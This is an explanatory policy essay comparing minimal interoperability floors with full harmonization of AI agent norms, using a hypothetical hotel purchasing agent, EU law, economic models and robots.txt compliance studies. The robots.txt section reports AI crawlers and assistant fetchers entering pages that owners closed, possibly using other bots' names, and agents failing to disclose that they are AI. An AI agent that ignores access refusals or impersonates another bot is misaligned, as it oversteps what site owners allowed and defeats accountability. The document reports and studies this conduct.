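# Minimal interoperability floors versus full harmonization of AI agent norms

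## AI agent norms and two ways to share them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying, browsing or negotiating, for a person or organization (its principal) with little step-by-step instruction. Agents interact with people and computer systems that their principals have never dealt with, often in other countries, so lawmakers, companies and engineers have begun to write rules for how agents should behave, called agent norms. A regime is any body of rules that can apply to an agent, such as a country's law, a payment network's terms or a shopping site's conditions of use. Regimes differ, and several can apply to one agent at once. One way to make them compatible is to agree worldwide on a small set of norms, leave the rest to each regime and build connections between the regimes. The other is to write one comprehensive code for everybody.

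### Agents among strangers

Researchers have no single definition of an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, took four conditions from earlier work. A system had to do most of a task without constant input, break a broad goal into steps, cope with loosely worded instructions, and change something outside the conversation. The last condition matters most here because an agent can place a bad order itself, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does harm when a person acts on it. The US standards agency NIST (2026), in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, described agents that already work alone for hours, manage email and shop for goods.

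The websites where agents do this belong to other people. Staufer and colleagues point out that a site's owner may have no relationship with the agent's developer and no means of negotiating terms with it. One such dispute began in November 2025, when Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over an agent that logs in to customers' Amazon accounts and places orders for them. A federal court in California temporarily barred the agent in March 2026. On August 4 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban because it thought Amazon was unlikely to prove a breach of the federal anti-hacking law. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court considered the user, not Perplexity, to be the one accessing the site through the agent. This was the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents may enter online platforms for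 their users, according to InternetUA's *Компанія Amazon програла у суді справу про заборону інструментів ШІ* (2026), which relays Reuters.

The court left that ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Later that month, Amazon moved to block a different agent, Meta's Muse. Amazon said Muse breaches the site's conditions of use by failing to identify itself, according to The News International's *Can AI agents shop freely online?* (2026). So an agent can comply with a statute while shopping and still breach a platform's policy, even within one country.

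### A purchasing agent and eight norms

Suppose a hotel in Chile gives its agent a budget and a shopping list: towels, a commercial dishwasher, cleaning chemicals. The agent goes looking for sellers in Germany, China and the United States. It may write to a sales clerk, fill in a web form or haggle with a seller's own agent. None of these sellers chose the hotel's agent or tested it. Eight norms are candidates for governing what it does:

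1. Say that it is an AI.
2. Prove its identity and its principal.
3. Obey an authenticated stop order, meaning a command to halt that provably comes from someone entitled to give it.
4. Respect a site's refusal of access.
5. Do not bluff in negotiation, for example by inventing a rival offer.
6. Keep logs of its actions for a set time.
7. Ask a human before spending above a limit.
8. Refuse goods that local law bans.

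Products on the market at the end of 2025 followed these norms patchily, if their documentation is a guide. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI for 21 of the 30. Seven published stable identifiers by which a website could recognize them, while six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections. ChatGPT Agent alone signed its web requests cryptographically. Twenty products documented a way to pause or stop the agent, but that gives control to the user, and a stop order that a harmed stranger or a foreign authority could trigger is a different thing. Four browser agents sought approval for risky steps such as payments. (The survey relied on public documents and some correspondence with developers and did not test the agents, so some of these gaps may be gaps in documentation only.)

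The law on disclosure is ahead of practice. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required developers to design interactive AI systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list AI agents among the examples and extend the duty to developers outside the EU whose systems' output is used there, unless that use is unforeseeable or unauthorized. The hotel's agent would therefore probably have to tell a German sales clerk that it is an AI. But the duty is owed to natural persons, so its wording does not cover an exchange between the agent and the seller's ordering software.

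### The two designs and what lies between them

An interoperability floor is a small set of agent norms that holds in every regime, while each regime decides the rest. For the hotel's agent, the floor might be the first three norms. Germany, China and the United States would each decide what rules, if any, to set on bluffing, logs and spending limits.

Under full harmonization, every regime applies the same comprehensive code and may neither weaken nor exceed it. The code would include all eight norms, with one log period, one spending limit and one list of banned goods.

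Minimum harmonization, a term from the study of EU law, falls between a minimal interoperability floor and full harmonization. The common code may cover as many subjects as a fully harmonized one, but each regime may add stricter rules. For example, Article 5 of the EU's cybersecurity directive NIS2, reproduced in RGPD's *Minimum harmonisation*, lets member states adopt "provisions ensuring a higher level of cybersecurity", as long as these are consistent with the rest of EU law. Full harmonization corresponds to what EU lawyers call maximum harmonization. Krämer and Onida point out in *Stricter Standards* that legal authors invented both labels, while the law itself refers to more stringent national measures.

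| Design | Subjects with a common rule | May a regime be laxer? | May a regime be stricter? | Log-keeping by the hotel's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interoperability floor | Few | No | Yes, unless the norm is a shared technical format | No common rule; each country picks a period |
| Minimum harmonization | Many | No | Yes | At least 6 months everywhere; Germany may ask for 24 |
| Full harmonization | All that matter | No | No | 12 months everywhere |

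The designs differ in how many subjects they cover and whether regimes may go further, and actual laws often mix the types clause by clause. The difference affects which law a national rule is tested against. Under the European Commission's *Guide on Articles 34-36 of the Treaty* (2021), once EU legislation has settled a matter exhaustively, national rules on it are judged only against that legislation. Where the legislation is partial, the general treaty ban on trade barriers still applies to whatever it left open.

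The norm about banned goods can use the same wording everywhere while its effect varies by country. Every country could agree that agents must refuse whatever the local list prohibits, without agreeing on a single item. That makes the norm easy to include in a floor. A full code would need one list, which would be harder to agree on. Even the EU's treaty lets member states restrict imports on grounds such as public morality, public security and health, provided the restriction is not disguised protectionism.

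### Why a floor alone does not open borders

An agent that meets the floor can still find the door shut. The clearest illustration is about fruit. California had since 1925 prohibited the sale of avocados with less than 8% oil, to keep unripe ones out of the shops. Federal rules judged the ripeness of Florida avocados by picking date, size and weight, and ignored oil. California turned away some Florida fruit that had passed the federal test, and the growers argued in court that a federal certificate ought to be enough. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers, Inc. v. Paul* (1963), they lost that argument. The federal rules were minimum standards, and minimum standards for picking and packing do not by themselves displace a state's control over what its shops sell. (The Court sent a separate question, whether California's rule unreasonably burdened trade between states,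 back for a new trial.)

The same thing could happen to the hotel's agent. Suppose it satisfies all three norms of the floor and keeps its logs for six months, but German law requires 24. The German seller turns it away, which the floor allows. The developer can rebuild the agent to German specifications, but must then deal with the Chinese and American ones too. Even finding out what these are takes work. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes firms that cannot tell which of the many AI rules and standards they should follow.

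### Stricter rules and conflicting rules

How serious this problem is depends on how the rules differ. In the avocado case, the Court noted that the fruit would have passed both tests if growers had left it on the tree a little longer. It contrasted this with two hypothetical bans, a federal one on avocados with more than 7% oil and a California one on those with less than 8%. No avocado could satisfy both, so the federal rule would have prevailed automatically.

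The same distinction applies to agents. Write $A_i$ for the set of behaviors that regime $i$ accepts. A single way of behaving works everywhere only if the intersection $A_1 \cap A_2 \cap \dots \cap A_n$ contains something. Take log-keeping, with $t$ the number of months:

- If three regimes require $t \geq 6$, $t \geq 12$ and $t \geq 24$, the rules are merely stricter or laxer than one another. An agent that keeps logs for 24 months satisfies all of them.
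- If one regime requires $t \geq 24$ and another, for privacy's sake, requires deletion by month 12, the rules conflict. No value of $t$ will do.
- If one requires $t \geq 12$ and another $t \leq 18$, neither is the stricter, yet 15 months satisfies both. The two avocado tests were roughly of this sort. Such a fit is fragile, since a third regime that insists on 24 months destroys it.

Most of the eight norms seem to differ in the first way. An agent that consults its principal on transactions above $100 also satisfies a regime that sets the limit at $500. An agent that stays out of every site that refuses it breaks no law by doing so, even where a court would have let it in. But meeting the strictest rule means that the hotel manager is interrupted more often and the hotel loses access to some shops.

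A real conflict is most likely over the identity norm. Suppliers of identity software mostly hold that no agent should be anonymous. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system, due to launch in the third quarter of 2026, that ties each agent to a verified person or company, its principal, but hides the principal from every business the agent deals with. One government agency holds the verified identity, another holds the link between agent and pseudonym, and an authority that wants the name must compel both. Several of the paper's authors work for bodies involved in the system, and the paper concedes that a state able to compel both agencies can always unmask the principal. Suppose the hotel were in China and German law required agents to name their principals to sellers. If Chinese law merely permits anonymity, the hotel can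 give its name and comply with both laws. There is a conflict in the Supreme Court's sense only if one country forbids what the other requires.

An agent need not behave identically everywhere. It can name its principal to a German seller and withhold the name from a Chinese one, so only rules that apply to the same transaction have to be compatible. But according to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), AI systems will need to work out which jurisdiction governs an action before they can apply its rules.

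### Three bridges

Regimes whose rules still differ above the floor need some way to connect. One candidate is mutual recognition, in which a regime accepts an agent because another regime has approved it under its own rules. A Chilean body tests the hotel's agent against Chilean norms (such testing or certification is called conformity assessment) and issues a certificate. The German side checks that the certificate is genuine and still valid, then admits the agent without applying the German log rule to it. *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* (Nicolaidis and Shaffer, 2005) describes this as a transfer of authority from the host country, where the transaction takes place, to the home country, and stresses that in practice it always comes with conditions. Recognition can remove even a true conflict, because one of the two rules no longer applies to the visiting agent. In a weaker version,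 Germany trusts the Chilean laboratory but has it test against German rules, which avoids a second test but does not remove the difference between the two countries' rules.

An equivalence decision is a formal finding by one regime that another's different rules protect as well as its own. Germany might conclude that keeping logs for six months and reporting faults immediately protects as well as keeping logs for 24 months. A country can make this finding alone and ask for nothing in return, whereas mutual recognition is reciprocal. Comparing the rules is the hard part, and Nicolaidis and Shaffer observe that what makes two systems compatible is "usually seriously contested".

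A gateway connects two sets of rules without changing either. IEEE's *Gateway* explains that in networking, it is a device that translates between networks with different protocols. For agents, the word also covers institutions that check and adjust what passes from one regime to another. A gateway in front of the Chinese sellers could convert the hotel's proof of identity into a local credential, attach a notice that the buyer is an AI and remove prohibited chemicals from the order. But it can only work with what reaches it, so it cannot recreate a log that the agent never kept and has no obvious way to tell whether a rival offer is a bluff.

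### Three tests

Robustness is how well a design keeps working when agents err, cheat or are attacked, or when something unforeseen happens. It can be judged by asking who can stop a failure and how far it spreads first. Suppose the hotel's agent malfunctions and orders ten thousand towels from every seller it finds. A stop order helps only if sellers and agents in all the countries involved accept the same proof of who may issue one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that where anyone may send in an agent, nobody yet has the authority to issue identities to all agents or cancel one, and that no single operator can halt a failure spreading through shared infrastructure. Writing a norm on stop orders into a floor or a full code does not by itself create anyone with that authority or power.

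Legitimacy is whether those who must follow a rule have good reason to accept the authority of those who set it. The test here is whether the people who live with a rule could shape or contest it. In the avocado case, the Court would not infer that Congress meant the federal ripeness rules to override California's protection of its own consumers, partly because a committee made up entirely of Florida growers and handlers had drafted them. *Governance by Design* (2026) proposes to avoid such problems by fixing worldwide only which functions of government an agent society must have, and leaving the content to each jurisdiction's politics. This may well be easier to accept, but it provides less compatibility than a floor does, because two countries can both have rules on logs that conflict.

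Innovation cost is the useful systems or rules that a design delays, makes more expensive or keeps anyone from trying, compared with what would have existed without it. NIST fears that without interoperability innovators will face "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption", which is a harm from having too little in common. The Ninth Circuit worried that a ban on Perplexity's agent "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Rules can be innovations too. If a worldwide code had already required every agent to name its principal to every seller, China could not have put its split-identity system into service without breaking the code, and nobody would find out whether the system works.

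## When one rule for all beats many rules with a bridge

Local rules leave room for experiments like China's split-identity system, but somebody has to build recognition arrangements or gateways to connect the different rules. These bridges cost money and sometimes introduce errors. A uniform rule needs no bridge but fits some places badly. Which loss is larger varies from norm to norm, so it makes sense to decide separately for each norm whether it should be uniform. The model below is only an illustration with hypothetical numbers, but it shows which facts about a norm decide the answer.

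### Five quantities

Take one norm and express every cost in dollars per agent per day:

- $g$ is the loss from one misread interaction, in which one side gets the other's rule wrong and acts on the mistake.
- $m$ is the amount of cross-border interaction, in dealings per day.
- $q$ is the share of those dealings that the bridge handles correctly.
- $k$ is the cost of the bridge itself.
- $d$ is the loss from a uniform rule that fits local preferences badly.

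If every country keeps its own rule, the bridge fails $m(1-q)$ times a day. Each failure costs $g$, and the bridge costs $k$ whether it fails or not. Under a uniform rule there is nothing to translate, and the whole cost is $d$. The uniform rule is therefore better when

$$g \cdot m \cdot (1-q) + k > d$$

Here is the calculation for two norms from the hotel example:

| | Log retention | Stop orders |
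|---|---|---|
| Loss per misread interaction, $g$ | 10 | 1,000 |
| Cross-border interaction, $m$ | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Share handled correctly, $q$ | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Cost of the bridge, $k$ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cost of local rules with a bridge | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Cost of a uniform rule, $d$ | 1 | 0.1 |
| Better choice | Local | Uniform |

For log retention, local rules with a bridge would still be the better option even if the bridge misread one interaction in four. With everything else the same, the uniform rule becomes better if foreign trade grows enough to push $m$ above 0.8.

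Stop orders should be uniform, mostly because countries lose so little by sharing one rule for them. Few people care which message format halts an agent, but if a bridge garbles a stop order, a faulty agent keeps running. (An agent would receive far fewer than 0.3 foreign stop orders a day, so $m$ is too high in that column, but the result holds because $k$ alone exceeds $d$.) However, $d$ is low only if the uniform rule is narrow. Countries may readily agree on how to verify a stop order's origin, but much less readily on which foreign authority may halt a domestic company's agent. If the uniform rule covered that as well, $d$ could easily exceed 3.2, and local rules would be better again.

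When $g$ and $d$ are both large, the better choice depends on $q$, how often the bridge is right. This may be the case for proof of identity. With $g = 100$, $m = 0.3$, $k = 0.2$ and $d = 2$, the loss under local rules is 1.7 if the bridge is right 95% of the time and 3.2 if it is right 90% of the time, compared with 2 under a single rule. To choose between them, a government would have to know the bridge's error rate to within a few percentage points, probably before anyone had run it at scale.

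### Who joins, and how high they set the floor

Economists have studied this trade-off in governments for decades. *International Unions* (Alesina, Angeloni and Etro, 2005) traces it to Wallace Oates, whose 1972 work started much of the research on which level of government should do what. In Oates's account, a central policy considers the effects that one place has on another (spillovers) but can't adapt to local preferences. The left side of the inequality is a kind of spillover loss, and $d$ is the loss from not adapting. Without spillovers, a uniform policy gives up local adaptation and gains nothing in return.

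Oates took the membership of the union as given. Alesina and colleagues let countries decide whether to join. In their model, country $i$ has income $y$, spends $x_i$ on a public good and ends up with

$$U_i = y - x_i + a_i H\Big(x_i + b \sum_{j \neq i} x_j\Big)$$

Here $a_i$ is how much the country values the good, $b$ is the fraction of the other members' spending that benefits it, and $H$ is a function that rises ever more slowly. For agents, $x_i$ could stand for the effort a country puts into making its agents safe, some of which protects foreigners. Alesina and colleagues call a union rigid if its members vote on one level of $x$ that all of them must adopt, as under full harmonization. The vote selects the median country's preferred level. Countries with very different preferences stay out, so the members also miss the spillovers those countries would have provided.

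The paper then adds more policies and compares two constitutions. Under the first, the union can take over any policy by majority vote at any time. Once the union exists, the median country wants to centralize everything, and countries that foresee this never join. Under the second, members first vote on a limited list of common policies and commit to it. The resulting union is at least as large as the first, centralizes no more policies and is preferred by a majority of its own members. For agent norms, this suggests that a treaty with a short, closed list would attract more countries than one whose members can keep adding norms. The evidence is thin. Alesina and colleagues admit that the many applications to join the EU seemed to contradict the prediction, although they saw the EU's falling popularity and the trouble over its draft constitution as support for it.

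The paper finds a drawback to floors that countries may exceed, which it calls federal mandates. Voters set them lower than they would set a uniform rule, because they expect the keenest members to do more anyway. The following table gives numbers for the paper's three-country example, with $b = 0.25$ and $H$ the natural logarithm. Payoffs leave out income, so a less negative number is better.

| Country | Value placed on the good, $a_i$ | Effort, uniform rule | Effort, floor | Payoff, uniform rule | Payoff, floor |
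|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least concerned | 0.5 | 1 | 0.56 | −0.80 | −0.50 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | −0.59 | −0.44 |
| Most concerned | 2 | 1 | 1.72 | −0.19 | −0.34 |

The most concerned country loses from the change to a floor, even though it is free to do as much as it likes, because it now supplies most of the safety that benefits the other two. The three countries together do better with the floor, so this is not a general argument for uniformity. But the countries most worried about agents may be the ones that oppose a floor, and they would have a reason to.

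### How many bridges, and how many in a row

The cost $k$ depends on the number of bridges. If each pair of regimes signs its own agreement, $n$ regimes need $n(n-1)/2$ agreements, or 190 for 20 regimes. Equivalence decisions go in only one direction, so 20 regimes would have to make 380 of them. With a central hub, each regime needs one connection, for a total of 20. A 21st regime would have to negotiate 20 pairwise agreements, but only one connection to a hub.

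The hub makes everybody dependent on whoever runs it. It also means every transaction goes through two connections, one into the hub and one out of it. If each works correctly 95% of the time, both work correctly in about 90% of transactions.

Longer chains are worse. The hotel's agent might reach a German factory through a payment network, a marketplace and a freight broker's agent, each of which has to translate between two sets of rules. Three bridges that are each right 95% of the time give $0.95^3 \approx 0.86$, so about one transaction in seven goes wrong somewhere. In the log example, where one bridge was right 90% of the time, three in a row are right only 73% of the time. The cost of keeping the norm local then rises from 0.5 to 1.01, even if the three bridges together cost no more than the single one did. That is just above the cost of the uniform rule, so the answer flips. (Multiplying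 like this assumes that the bridges fail independently and that no bridge repairs an earlier one's mistake. If all three fail on the same unusual transactions, the chain is right nearly as often as a single bridge.)

### What bridges do to the rules they connect

In practice, a bridge changes what people on either side choose, so the local rules may not stay fixed, as this section has assumed so far. David and Bunn (1991), in *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux*, the French publication of a study from the late 1980s, show this for American electricity between 1890 and 1910. The rotary converter, a machine that turned direct current into alternating current and vice versa, connected the two incompatible systems without anybody having to agree on a standard. According to David and Bunn, it helped alternating current to expand and drive out direct current. A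 bridge between two countries' agent rules might similarly let the more popular set spread until the other is hardly worth keeping, which would produce a uniform rule that no legislature had chosen.

Farrell and Saloner (1992), in *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces*, studied markets in which a converter makes two technologies partly compatible. They found that these markets are often inefficient without converters, but that adding converters can make them worse. According to *The Economics of Networks*, this happens because some buyers will choose the inferior technology plus a converter when the better technology would have benefited everyone else more. These buyers consider their own convenience but not how their choice affects the people they connect with.

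Suppose ten countries start with a common rule. To each of them, a trading partner under the same rule is worth 1 point, a partner behind one bridge 0.9, and a partner behind two bridges 0.81. A country that replaces the common rule with its own gains 1.2 points from the better local fit, after subtracting the resources spent on a bridge back to the common rule.

| What the other nine countries do | This country keeps the common rule | This country adopts its own rule |
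|---|---|---|
| Keep the common rule | 9.0 | 9.3 |
| Adopt their own rules | 8.1 | 8.5 |

Each country is better off leaving, whatever the others do. Once all have left, each has 8.5 points, down from 9, and none can gain by going back alone. Without bridges nobody would have left, since the first to leave would have lost all nine partners. The loss depends on the numbers, and if local fit were worth 2 points, the countries would be right to leave.

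Someone also has to pay for the bridge. *The Provision of (Two-Way) Converters in the Transition Process* (Choi, 1993) models an established group of users and a growing group with a newer, incompatible technology. A two-way converter helps both groups no matter who buys it, so each would rather wait for the other to buy it. In the simplest version of the model, if the established users end up buying, they wait exactly twice as long as would be best for everyone. If the established group is large enough at the start, the newcomers pay, and they keep paying even after they become the majority. Countries that write their agent rules late could end up in the newcomers' position.

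Owners of a popular system may not want a bridge. Farrell and Saloner found that the only supplier of one technology may have a reason to make conversion costly. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) gives the example of Atari, which built a converter so that its customers could play Nintendo's games. Nintendo blocked it by asserting intellectual property in an encryption chip. A shopping platform that profits from its own agent has a similar reason to obstruct other people's agents.

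*Compatibility and Proprietary Standards* models an incumbent and a new entrant that negotiate over converters. Unless network effects are very large, they agree to supply converters cheaply, and both firms gain. Part of the gain comes from weaker price competition, though, so customers do not necessarily share it. Farrell and Simcoe add that converters avoid long deadlocks, because nobody has to settle on a standard beforehand, and that no single party bears the whole cost of switching. But they also note that device drivers, the programs that translate between an operating system and hardware such as printers, are widely believed to be the most common cause of system failures. They conclude that a dedicated standard may be better for heavily used connections, which matches the role of $m$ in the inequality.

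### How thin a shared layer can be

Computer engineers faced the problem of bridges when they first tried to connect separate networks. Padlipsky, in *Gateways, Architectures, and Heffalumps*, warned early on about the shortcomings of gateways that have to translate. The Internet instead uses a common layer in which every network carries the same simple data packets, whatever cables or radio links lie below and whatever programs run above. Farrell and Simcoe say this layer is arguably a converter itself. It resembles a hub that consists of a shared rule, and it is probably the closest technical equivalent of an interoperability floor.

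Engineers call this design the hourglass, after its narrow middle. Beck (2016), in *On the Hourglass Model*, asks what the narrowness achieves. Let $S$ be a specification of the shared layer, in other words a list of what it promises. Let $\text{pre}(S)$ be the set of systems that can support the layer from below and $\text{post}(S)$ the set of applications that people can build on top of it. One specification is weaker than another if everything it promises follows from what the other promises. Beck's theorem is that if $S_1$ is weaker than $S_2$, then

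$$\text{pre}(S_1) \supseteq \text{pre}(S_2) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{post}(S_1) \subseteq \text{post}(S_2)$$

A system that can provide the longer list of guarantees can also provide the shorter one, and an application that needs only the shorter list also works with the longer one. So the weaker layer, the one with the shorter list, has at least as many possible systems below it and at most as many possible applications above it.

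For agent norms, the systems below are the countries and platforms that can put the floor into effect, and the applications above are the kinds of dealings that strangers' agents can safely have with each other. Nearly every country or platform could adopt a floor with three norms. But an automated auction that works only if nobody bluffs could not rely on that floor, because the floor doesn't rule out bluffing. The organizers would have to add a no-bluffing rule themselves and find a way to enforce it.

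Beck advises first deciding which applications are necessary, then finding the weakest layer that supports them all, which he calls minimally sufficient. The argument then shifts to what counts as necessary, and he points out that everyone has a strong incentive to include their own applications. A floor needs few rules if it only has to let agents buy goods and let people stop them, but it needs more if agents must also be able to negotiate long-term contracts without human review.

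Some norms can be added to the floor without excluding anyone. *Exposed Buffer Architecture* (2022) notes that strengthening a layer sometimes leaves the set of supporting systems, or the set of applications, unchanged. For example, if every country already required agents to say that they are AI, adding that norm would exclude nobody.

The theorem also implies that making a shared layer thinner, by itself, reduces the number of uses it can support. This contradicts the common belief that the Internet has such varied uses because its shared layer is thin. Beck attributes the variety to the designers' choice of a few independent building blocks that combine well. His example is Unix, an operating system that shares this design. Older systems let only privileged code start a new process. Unix made this a very simple operation that any program could call, and programmers used it for things its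 designers had not planned, including a variety of new command languages. The same openness let programs overwhelm a machine by starting too many processes, a weakness that persists. A thin floor for agents would probably lead to some unplanned uses and some similar weaknesses.

The hardest question here is how much security to put in the shared layer, and Beck's examples support different answers. The Grid, a project for sharing computers between research institutions, required every user and resource to hold a certificate from a hierarchy of authorities under the US Department of Energy or a similar body. A layer without that requirement could have been implemented in more ways, though Beck leaves open how much the requirement held the Grid back. But he also recalls David Clark, one of the Internet's architects, saying he regretted the lack of security in its shared layer. Agent norms involve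 the same tradeoff, because a floor that includes stop orders also needs a way to authenticate them. That makes the floor more demanding than the three short norms suggest, and some regimes may be unable or unwilling to support it.

### What the models omit

Governments and companies can influence several of the five quantities that the inequality treats as given. A platform can lower $q$ by publishing poor documentation. A government that wants to protect its own firms can overstate $d$. Alesina and colleagues also mention that even if a central authority could set a different policy for each country, countries would choose their representatives strategically, and the result would still be inefficient.

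*International Unions* also leaves out differences in power. All its countries are the same size and have one vote each, whereas a large market can often get its rule adopted without a vote. Farrell and Simcoe see an advantage in this, since a dominant player can end a deadlock quickly, but the quality of the outcome then depends on who that player is. The inequality doesn't capture this problem because $d$ is an average. If a uniform rule copies what the EU and China already do, they lose nothing and Chile may lose a great deal, yet $d$ can still be small.

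The model also assumes that a uniform rule works. If all agents accept the same kind of stop order, one forged order or stolen key could halt agents everywhere at once, while different local rules would limit the damage. In the worked example, uniform stop orders were ahead by 3.1 dollars per agent per day, so an expected loss from worldwide forgery greater than that would reverse the result. Expected losses from rare disasters are also very hard to estimate.

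Finally, people's preferences and the reliability of bridges can both change. People who do not mind agents that bluff today may object after one has cheated them, and a gateway that misreads one transaction in ten may improve with use. A country with its own rule can amend it in response, but amending a uniform rule would require all 20 regimes to agree, and those that the old rule suits have little reason to agree.

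## Robots.txt: a minimal rule for web agents and the attempt to extend it

The Robots Exclusion Protocol is a minimal rule for bots, or crawlers, which are programs that load web pages by themselves. It gives a site's owner a standard way to ask bots to keep out of some or all of its pages. The protocol dates from 1994, when bots had begun to cause problems on the early web. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the Internet's technical standards, published it as a formal specification, RFC 9309, in 2022, and people are now trying to amend it. Of the eight norms for the hotel's agent, respecting a site's refusal of access is probably the closest to having a worldwide floor already.

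### How the file works

The owner puts a plain text file called robots.txt at the top level of the site. Suppose the German towel supplier publishes this one:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /trade-prices/
Allow: /trade-prices/sample.html
```

A bot that follows the protocol goes through four steps:

1. It fetches robots.txt before it loads anything else.
2. It looks for a block that carries its own name. GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, finds one. Every other bot uses the block with the asterisk.
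3. It compares the page it wants with the paths in that block. If two lines match, the longer path wins.
4. If no line matches, it may load the page.

So GPTBot may load only robots.txt. The hotel's agent may load the whole site except the trade prices, where it may load only the sample page. Many owners also add a crawl-delay line to ask bots to wait a certain number of seconds between pages, although the official protocol does not include it.

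The supplier cannot use robots.txt to let the hotel's agent read a price while forbidding it to train a model on the page, place an order or bluff. The file also has no way to verify the name a bot gives or to stop a bot that ignores its rules. It is a very weak specification in the terms of Beck's hourglass theorem. Any server that can hold a text file can support it, which helps explain why it spread so widely, but people can build few things on it that depend on bots behaving well.

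### Who complies

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested how often bots obey robots.txt. They logged visits to 36 of their university's websites for 40 days in early 2025 and found 130 bots that gave a recognizable name. On one busy site, they also changed the robots.txt file every two weeks. The university's usual file, which disallows only three minor paths, was the baseline. A stricter file set a 30-second delay between pages for every bot, the next allowed only one directory, and the last disallowed the whole site. The last two files exempted eight search bots, including Googlebot.

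| Bot | 30-second delay | One directory only | Whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all requests | 0.618 | 0.314 | 0.261 |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | 0.910 | 0.131 | 1.000 |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 0.634 | 0.305 | 1.000 |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 0.480 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | 0.933 | 0.900 | 0.202 |
| Applebot (Apple) | 0.841 | 0.444 | 0.043 |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 0.398 | 0.000 | 0.028 |
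| Headless browsers | 0.036 | 0.278 | 0.011 |

For the delay, the figures are the share of pauses that lasted at least 30 seconds. For the other two files, they are the share of requests that stayed within what the file allowed. (A headless browser is an ordinary browser that runs without a window, usually under the control of a script.)

The paper's main finding is that average compliance fell as the files became stricter. The trend is real but somewhat less damning than it looks. Many bots already left 30 seconds between pages under the usual file, so the first column partly reflects what they did anyway. The averages also give more weight to bots that make more requests, and a bot that obeys a total ban soon has little reason to make any, so it counts for less. The bots of the best-known AI developers do not follow the trend. Both of OpenAI's bots and Anthropic's ClaudeBot complied completely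 with the total ban, while ChatGPT-User did worst on the partial ban. The data come from a single site, where each file was in place for two weeks.

Developers' promises did not always predict whether their bots would comply. Apple had promised that its bot would respect robots.txt and Perplexity had not, yet PerplexityBot complied better than Applebot on every file. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier test of seven AI crawlers in which only Bytespider did not comply, and it was also the only one whose developer had made no promise.

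In each of the two stricter periods, 15 of 47 bots never opened the file, so they could not learn what the owner wanted. On other sites, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked it again within a week, so a new restriction may take a long time to have an effect. Some bots may also have used another bot's name. More than 99% of the traffic under the name Googlebot came from one Google network, but a few requests came from more than twenty other networks, including several hosting companies. Kim and colleagues found 18 names with a similar pattern, mostly with very few suspicious requests. They cannot prove that these were impostors, but any bot can call itself Googlebot and claim its exemptions. A refusal addressed to a named bot is only as reliable as the name, so this norm depends on another from the hotel's list, proof of identity, and a floor that included only the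 first would have the same weakness.

### Pages that a person asked for

Developers of AI assistants now disagree about whether robots.txt applies when an assistant loads a web page to answer a user's question. On December 9, 2025, OpenAI removed the wording about robots.txt compliance from its documentation for ChatGPT-User, the bot it uses for this, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. OpenAI says the rules may not apply because a user started the action, and Perplexity takes the same view of its own page fetcher. On March 20, 2026, Google added Google-Agent to its list of "user-triggered fetchers", which generally ignore robots.txt for the same reason. Anthropic had said in February that all three of its bots comply, including the one that fetches pages for users.

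PPC Land also reports figures for the first half of 2026 from TollBit, a company that sells content licensing and bot monitoring and so stands to gain if publishers distrust robots.txt. About 15% of the AI page fetchers that TollBit identified on European sites reached pages that the owners had closed to them. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each did so on nearly half of the European sites whose files named them. TollBit counts every such request as a bypass, even if the developer has announced that the file does not apply, and so takes one side of the dispute for granted. Unfamiliar bots can also look more compliant than they are, because fewer sites have written rules against them. Only 9% of European sites refuse Anthropic's page fetcher, for example, compared with 26% in North America.

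It is unclear whether these figures are connected with OpenAI's change of wording. ChatGPT-User had obeyed the total ban on the university site in early 2025, but it had mostly disregarded the partial ban there, and a single university site is hard to compare with a vendor's sample.

The case for an exemption is that nobody expects a person's web browser to consult robots.txt, and an assistant that opens one page for one person does the same job as a browser. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly when it treated the user, not Perplexity, as the one entering Amazon's site. Site owners can reply that the person never visits the site. Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of more than 20% of web domains, argues that an advertisement on a page is a sign that the owner meant a human to see it.

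If the German supplier's robots.txt file closes its price list to all bots, an Anthropic assistant should stay out, but an OpenAI assistant may still open the list. Both companies still use the same file format, but they no longer share a norm for obeying it. The inequality used earlier to compare uniform and local rules relied on the assumption that a uniform rule can't be misread. Here the written rule is the same for everyone, yet the supplier cannot predict which assistants its refusal will keep out. A floor therefore has to define which agents it covers as well as what they must do, and that definition may need revision when a new kind of agent appears.

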